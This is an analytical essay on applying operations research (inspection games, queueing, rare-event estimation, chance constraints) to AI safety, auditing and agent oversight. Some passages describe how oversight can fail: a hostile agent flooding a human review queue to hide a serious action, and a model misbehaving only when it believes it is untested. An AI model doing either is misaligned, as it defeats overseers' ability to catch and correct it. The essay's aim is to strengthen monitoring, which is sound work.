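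The experts rated formal verification 3.82 for importance, not far below "agree", but only 3.09 for tractability. They appear to have thought proofs would be valuable but hard to obtain, which fits the explanations based on cost and missing definitions better than the one based on ignorance.

The survey is too small to settle the matter, since some areas, including the one ranked first, had only three or four raters. The question about severe harm set a threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, which disadvantages research on everyday discrimination, and the two-year horizon disadvantages slow mathematical research. All six areas of fairness received too few ratings to rank, as did safe reinforcement learning outside language models. Low scores also don't necessarily keep researchers away. The analysis of features and circuits inside a model ranked 60th, below formal verification,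 although interpretability accounts for about a third of recent safety papers.

A better argument for the alignment researchers than the ranking is that, when they began working on language models, nobody could write down what a good answer was. A better way to optimize a known objective would not have helped until RLHF supplied an objective.

Language models also accept almost any input. Navaie, who wants much stricter standards of evidence, concedes that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system. A proof about a small, well-defined set of inputs can cover more cases than testing but still leaves out nearly everything users might type. It could also make people overconfident if they forget how narrow it is. Monitoring a model in use can at least reveal failures that nobody thought to define beforehand.

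These arguments justify neglecting exact verification and largely justify neglecting formal uncertainty sets for text. They are much less convincing for methods that need few resources and work with the learned scores developers already have. Constraints on expected harm are the best example. The learned scores may be wrong, but with a stated limit, developers can notice when a model exceeds it.

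Tests with large models would be needed to justify preferring weighted rewards over constraints, but few such comparisons are public. In the clearest one, Meta's experiment, the constrained method did better than a standard RLHF algorithm. It did not use a Lagrange multiplier, the usual OR way of enforcing constraints, so the result is evidence for constraints but not for that way of enforcing them.

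## Where operations research remains underused

AI agents now place orders, run code and manage schedules with little supervision, which brings AI safety closer to the problems OR was developed to solve. An agent's budget, its deadlines and the number of people available to check its work are easy to quantify, whereas what makes an answer harmful is hard to specify. Four OR tools suit these agents well: inspection games, queueing theory, rare-event estimation and chance constraints. Safety researchers already use some of these tools but have barely used others.

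### More autonomy, more structure

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers in business and engineering schools, makes the fullest case for giving operations research a larger role. It argues that an AI system needs more formal structure as people give it more freedom to act, which it calls the autonomy paradox. A manager who reads an AI's suggestion can reject an impossible plan, but when the system carries out its own plans, an impossible one is rejected only if the designers have built in a check.

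One account describes three roles for operations research (OR), depending on how much of the work is automated. When people make the decisions, OR is a solver that recommends a plan. When a model proposes actions and people supervise, OR is a guardrail that checks each proposal against limits. When the system runs by itself, OR specialists are its architects and write the rules it works under. Electricity grids have been moving from the first role toward the third. Operators once carried out plans recommended by optimal power flow calculations. As control becomes automatic, OR specialists increasingly write requirements for the controllers, such as how much reserve power to keep.

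An architect also has to plan for failure. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues propose a scheme in which breaching a hard threshold narrows the range of actions open to the system. If breaches persist, the system switches to a conservative policy, and if a high-risk state lasts, a person must give approval before the system commits to anything. In a supply chain, the warning sign might be growing swings in orders, and the conservative policy might be a simple restocking rule.

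The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments of its own. Its best evidence is a 2025 laboratory study of the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain, in which agents built on leading generative models had lower total costs than human teams. The gains depended heavily on rules such as budget caps, which prevent panic ordering.

The argument is convincing for what Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues call structural constraints, such as a warehouse's capacity. It is much weaker for semantic constraints, which concern the content of an output. An agent could respect every stock limit and still send a customer an abusive message, so assured autonomy would supplement alignment training rather than replace it.

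### Flow models or language models?

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues prefer flow-based generators to language models for the core of such a system. A flow-based generator draws a random starting point and moves it along a path set by a differential equation until it becomes an output, such as a possible month of demand. The same starting point always leads to the same output, so an auditor can replay what happened. A language model, by contrast, usually picks each token partly at random.

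Replay is a weak reason to prefer flows, because a developer can also make a language model always pick the likeliest token, or save the random numbers it used. Replay also doesn't make a plan feasible. Suppose a generator draws a number z between 0 and 1 and tells the relief depot to send 4z large trucks and 10 − 8z small ones. Every plan uses 10 drivers, but it needs 10 + 4z barrels of fuel and the depot has only 12. The half of the plans with z above 0.5 are therefore infeasible, and replaying one of them produces the same infeasible plan.

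A designer could repair the generator by sending 2z large trucks and 10 − 4z small ones, which never uses more than 12 barrels. But the designer would have to know the fuel limit, and could then just as easily have a program reject any plan from a language model that exceeds it, so the guarantee comes from the constraint. A flow also produces fractions of trucks, so the proposal adds a mixed-integer program for problems that need whole numbers.

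Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues concede much of this. They do not claim that flows perform better empirically, and they warn that a deterministic system with the wrong rules can spread an error faster. They would also still use language models to interpret requests and explain decisions. Flows seem sensible for simulating demand, weather or power cuts, where the outputs are numbers that must obey physical laws. For an agent that reads email and writes code, the paper gives little reason to prefer a flow to a language model with a solver checking its plans.

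### Auditing a developer that might cheat

Rules for companies that build AI also need enforcement. A developer may promise to test its models and report incidents, but an auditor has time to check only some of those promises. Bernhard von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes the general problem, in which an inspector with limited resources verifies that an inspectee meets legal obligations it has an incentive to violate. Melvin Dresher studied an early version for arms control at RAND in 1962. The goal is ideally an inspection scheme that induces legal behaviour (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, *Inspection games in arms control*, 1996). Researchers have since applied such games to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

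Say a developer gains 1 by secretly skipping a safety test and loses 9 if an auditor catches it. With a chance p of detection, cheating is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p.

At p = 10% this is zero, and at any higher chance honesty pays better. An auditor therefore doesn't need to check everything.

The auditor has incentives too. Suppose an audit always finds any violation, costs the auditor 1, and brings a benefit of 5 if it finds one. Auditing is then worthwhile only if the developer cheats at least 20% of the time. If neither side can commit in advance, the game has an equilibrium in which the auditor checks 10% of the time and the developer cheats 20% of the time. Raising the developer's loss from being caught from 9 to 19 halves the auditing, to 5%, but leaves the cheating at 20%, because that figure depends only on the auditor's costs and benefits.

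An auditor who commits to checking slightly more than 10% of the time can stop the cheating altogether. Almost every audit will then find nothing, and whoever pays for the audits will be tempted to cut them. This is a good argument for setting the audit rate by law.

Timing also matters. In Dresher's game, the inspected party can count the inspector's visits. If an auditor can visit only once a year and comes in the first half, the developer can safely cheat in the second. The auditor's best plan is to come early with probability 1/11, and cheating still earns the developer 1/11 on average. If the developer couldn't tell whether the auditor had already come, the auditor could choose a half by coin toss and have a 50% chance of detecting cheating in either one, far more than needed to deter it. Auditors can get a similar effect by keeping open a small chance of a second visit, or by examining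 records from the whole year.

### Audit laws and AI treaties

Illinois has become the first US state to require independent annual audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts in 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

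The chance that an audit finds a violation depends on what the auditor checks and how reliably they notice faults, not on the annual schedule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the literature on inspection games and gives a data protection example in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. At 32%, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $320,000, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. Most of the deterrence would have to come from elsewhere, such as lost customers or lawsuits. Checking all 20 controls would raise the chance of finding the fault in one audit to 80%, and choosing the riskiest controls to check would also help.

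*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause in AI development agreed by two rival countries. In the main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country. Secretly resuming development is worth 3.2 if the rival doesn't find out in time and 1.0 if it does. The two choices have equal expected value when the chance of timely detection is 32%, even though cheating would still succeed 68% of the time.

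Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could catch up with the leader faster. The time to respond shrinks from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring has to become more intensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain workable for almost 32 months, and at twice the cost it would never start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the direction of these effects is more useful than the exact timing.

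The same logic can apply between two AI models. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write code and another to decide when to challenge it. As in the example above, the analysis finds that stronger penalties for the first model weaken the second one's incentive to check. A third program therefore adjusts the rewards during training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced coding hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. The work starts from Gary Becker's 1968 economics of crime, so it developed in parallel with operations research.

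*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models unannounced audits of whether a company has removed someone's data from a trained model. Such studies now apply inspection games to AI governance, but their numbers are mostly assumptions. Nobody outside a developer knows what it would gain by skipping a test, and detection rates are uncertain because, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) analyses more than 20 ways to check compliance, such as sensors on AI chips. Inspection games could help governments decide which of these are worth paying for.

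The auditors may also have a conflict of interest, since the company they inspect often pays them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses this risk in its proposal for outside audits of leading developers. California has created a register of AI auditors and a process for setting their standards, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Inspection games would suit those standards because regulators could require a minimum detection rate and test it by planting known faults. The method is underused here, although the theory is decades old and the new laws already provide the auditors.

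### When flagged actions wait for a person

Many plans for supervising AI agents have a monitor flag suspicious actions for a person to review. That person becomes a bottleneck. Queueing theory, which began with Agner Erlang's 1909 work on telephone traffic, describes how bottlenecks behave.

The standard model has one reviewer, flags that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer can clear μ flags an hour and λ arrive, the average time from flag to decision is

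1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours.

If a reviewer can clear 10 flags an hour, the average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review is half an hour when 8 flags arrive per hour and two hours when 9.5 arrive. The review itself takes six minutes on average, and the rest is waiting. An increase of less than 20% in the number of flags therefore quadruples the delay. If 10 or more arrive per hour, the queue grows without limit.

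Review delays can make a more sensitive monitor less safe. Suppose a harmful action does its damage one hour after the monitor flags it, unless the reviewer stops it first. One setting of the monitor catches 80% of harmful actions and sends the reviewer 8 flags an hour. A more sensitive setting catches 90% and sends 9.5. In this model, the reviewer decides on 86% of flags within an hour at the first setting, but 39% at the second. The first setting therefore stops 69% of harmful actions in time and the second stops 35%, even though the second would score better in a test of the monitor alone.

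Managers can shorten the wait without making anyone work faster. If two reviewers each receive 8 flags an hour, a decision takes 30 minutes from the flag's arrival with separate queues but 17 minutes with a shared one, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog. Reviewing urgent flags first shortens their wait even more. If 9.5 flags arrive an hour and one in 19 is urgent, a single reviewer who takes urgent flags first decides on them an average of 12 minutes after they arrive. The others take about 2 hours and 6 minutes, only slightly longer than they would if urgent flags had no priority.

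The closest existing research applies operations research directly, but to content moderation on social media. In 2024 Thodoris Lykouris and Wentao Weng of MIT modelled a platform where an AI decides which posts to remove and which to send to a limited number of human moderators. They showed that fixed thresholds can work badly because they don't adjust for the current backlog or the AI's uncertainty. Research on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, also accounts for the scarcity of reviewers. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research tested methods that send only the most suspicious code to trusted people. They treated human attention as a fixed number of checks, which leaves out delay.

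Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues list human workload among the factors in setting alarm thresholds, and an unstable queue among the warning signs to monitor, but they don't develop a queueing model. They also cite research that uses queueing to schedule a language model's computations. So far, OR has done more to speed up models' answers than to speed up human review of them.

The simple formula has limits. If most reviews take a minute or two but a few take hours, and the standard deviation of review times is twice the average, the average time to clear a flag at 8 flags an hour rises from 30 minutes to 66. Flags also come in bursts, since one faulty update can make thousands of agents misbehave together, and a hostile agent could flood the queue to hide one serious action. Tired reviewers may start approving everything. Some actions, such as deleting a database, take effect in seconds, so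 either the agent has to wait for approval or a program has to block the action.

OR researchers have queueing models that account for bursts of flags, priorities and tired staff, but they lack data because developers publish little about how many flags their monitors raise or how long people take to review them. Queueing is the clearest case of an underused method. It takes little effort to apply, it needs no definition of harm beyond the monitor's own, and developers could use it on records they already keep.

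### Failures too rare to sample

Monitoring deals with failures in use, but developers would rather find them before release, and random testing is a slow way to find rare ones. If a model fails once in 10,000 requests, the chance that n random tests all succeed is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 30,000. A developer therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 tests if one fails. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. At a rate of 1 in a million, a service that answers a billion requests a day would still fail about 1,000 times a day.

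Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by testing suspicious cases more often and then correcting for it. Suppose one request in 1,000 mentions a certain chemical, and the model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of those requests and to no others. The true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so plain testing needs 100,000 requests on average to find one failure. If a tester instead wrote 2,000 requests, half of which mentioned the chemical, the model would fail on about 10. Such requests are 500 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/500. The estimate is 10 ÷ 500 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 100,000, from a fiftieth of the tests.

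Importance sampling, which Herman Kahn and Andrew Marshall of RAND described in an OR journal in 1953, has already helped researchers test the safety of automated vehicles. In 2016 Ding Zhao, Henry Lam (an OR researcher) and colleagues used it to simulate dangerous lane changes by other drivers, and reported that it made testing 2,000 to 20,000 times faster.

Two groups have applied rare-event methods to language models. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center compared several of these methods on small transformers with up to four layers. They estimated how often random input would make a given token the model's top choice. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the token more likely, gave the best estimates.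 A second approach fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated to the extremes. Both did better than plain sampling.

Importance sampling works only if the search finds the inputs that cause failures. In the chemical example, a second failure triggered by an unsuspected phrase would probably never appear in the 2,000 tests. A model that misbehaves only when it is given proof that it isn't being tested would be even harder to catch, since the testers might not be able to produce that proof. Wu and Hilton studied extrapolation partly for such cases, so its weaker results are disappointing.

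In 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Erik Jones used extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate, for example, the worst flood in 1,000 years from a much shorter record. The team measured the probability p that each test request would draw out a harmful response and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores followed a regular pattern as the number of requests grew, so the team could extrapolate to more requests than it had tested.

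Suppose the worst of 1,000 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and each tenfold increase in requests adds 0.5 to the highest score. The worst of a million requests would then succeed 4.6% of the time. A developer who saw only the first 1,000 would not know that such a request existed. In the experiments, the forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the researchers had tested, and the behaviours forecast included help with dangerous chemistry. The forecasts assume that later requests resemble the tested ones, but a determined attacker's requests won't.

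Some systems are simple enough that their probability of failure can be calculated without sampling. *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (Maaz and Chan, 2025) studies systems that move randomly between a few states, with probabilities predicted by a machine learning model. Suppose that each day a machine has a 10% chance of being safely retired and a chance f of failing, which a learned model predicts from its age and use. The probability that it eventually fails is f ÷ (f + 0.1). If f is at most 1 in 100,000 for every machine of a certain type, that probability stays below 0.01%. An optimization program can search all possible ages and uses for the highest value, using the same encodings of neural networks as the verifiers. Maaz and Chan, who are industrial engineers, solved such problems up to 100 times faster than leading solvers. Their main interest is healthcare.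 The method would not work for a conversation with a chatbot, which has far too many states.

A leading developer and a well-known alignment group have both worked on rare-event estimation, so alignment research has not neglected it. The work is still at an early stage, and most of the remaining obstacles concern language models themselves. Testers need a reliable way to recognize failures and a realistic distribution of requests, which better statistics cannot provide.

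### Limits on the probability of harm

An estimate of how often a model fails is more useful alongside a limit on how often it may. In 1959 Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance-constrained programming in *Management Science*. A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability:

P(harm ≤ limit) ≥ 1 − ε.

The relief depot could require a 95% probability that at least 15 tonnes arrive. The bridge floods one day in ten, so it does not meet this requirement, and the depot would use the road. If 90% were enough, the depot could use the bridge.

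Safe RLHF limits a model's average cost, so nine very cautious answers can offset a seriously harmful one. Chance constraints avoid this weakness, since a rule that at most 1% of answers may have a cost above zero would reject a model that gives one such harmful answer in every ten. But a chance constraint ignores how far an answer exceeds the limit, so OR researchers often prefer conditional value at risk (CVaR) or use both.

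Existing training methods could handle a simple chance constraint. If harmful answers are scored 1 and all others 0, the expected score is the probability of harm, which an ordinary Lagrange multiplier can limit. Agents need a stricter limit on each step because small risks add up. An agent that takes 100 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of harm, causes harm in about 9.5% of its tasks. To keep that figure below 1%, each step can have at most about a 0.01% chance of harm.

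*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies chance constraints directly to AI output. A user might require that fewer than 1% of a chatbot's responses be harmful. A second model classifies possible responses as safe or unsafe, and a set of labelled examples shows how often it is wrong. An optimization program then picks the best response whose estimated risk is within the limit. The classifier also learns from the labelled examples, which could make it look more reliable than it is, so the method tests it conservatively.

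At similar performance, outcomes were safer than with earlier methods by a factor of up to 28 in production planning, 140 in simulated control tasks and 3 in text generation. Kim and colleagues proved that the limits hold under certain conditions, and that more labelled data improve the trade-off between safety and performance. The much smaller gain for text fits the pattern of the other OR methods.

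Labelling responses is the main cost. If 5 of 1,000 responses that the classifier accepted turn out to be harmful, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be just over 1%. Limits on the rate of severe harms would have to be far lower, and checking them could take millions of labelled responses.

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes replacing labels with simulation. The system would run each candidate policy through many simulated futures and reject any whose probability of breaking a rule, or whose CVaR, exceeds a set limit. It would then pick the remaining policy with the best average outcome. This keeps limits separate from goals, as OR does, but the estimates depend on how accurate the simulations are. Even with perfect simulations, 1,000 runs with no violations would show only that the true violation rate is below about 0.3%.

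These proposals have had little influence on mainstream alignment work, although chance constraints suit agents well. Chance constraints are therefore underused for actions that a program can check, such as payments or changes to files. For harmful text, measuring the probability is a bigger problem than constraining it.

### Numbers in safety frameworks

Leading developers publish safety frameworks in which they explain when a model would be too dangerous to release without more protection. In 2025 the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied mainly on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. Some gave numbers for the size of a disaster. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't set a maximum probability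 for such an event.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI likewise defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, and lets developers design their own risk management. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the aim as generating evidence for later policy. That is a reasonable start, but a company can fully follow its own framework without stating how much risk it accepts.

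xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, did publish numerical limits in August 2025. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. These limits are easy to check and very loose. They also apply to a set of test questions, so they don't limit the probability of harm in the world.

Aviation has a stricter limit. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Engineers can work with this limit because they have failure records for parts and know how the parts fit together, but nobody has comparable records for an AI-assisted pandemic.

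In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended, as a compromise, that developers state how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the thresholds, because estimates of risk are still unreliable. This would at least show whether two companies with similar capability thresholds were accepting very different risks. Companies have a reason to refuse, since a published limit amounts to an admission that they expect some people to be harmed, and lawyers could quote it after an accident.

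Everyday failures of AI agents, such as deleting the wrong file or overspending a budget, are a better place to start setting numerical limits than pandemics. These failures happen often enough to count, and a program can usually detect them. A developer could set a limit such as one unauthorized payment per 100,000 tasks, test whether the agent meets it before release, and let an auditor check the records afterwards.
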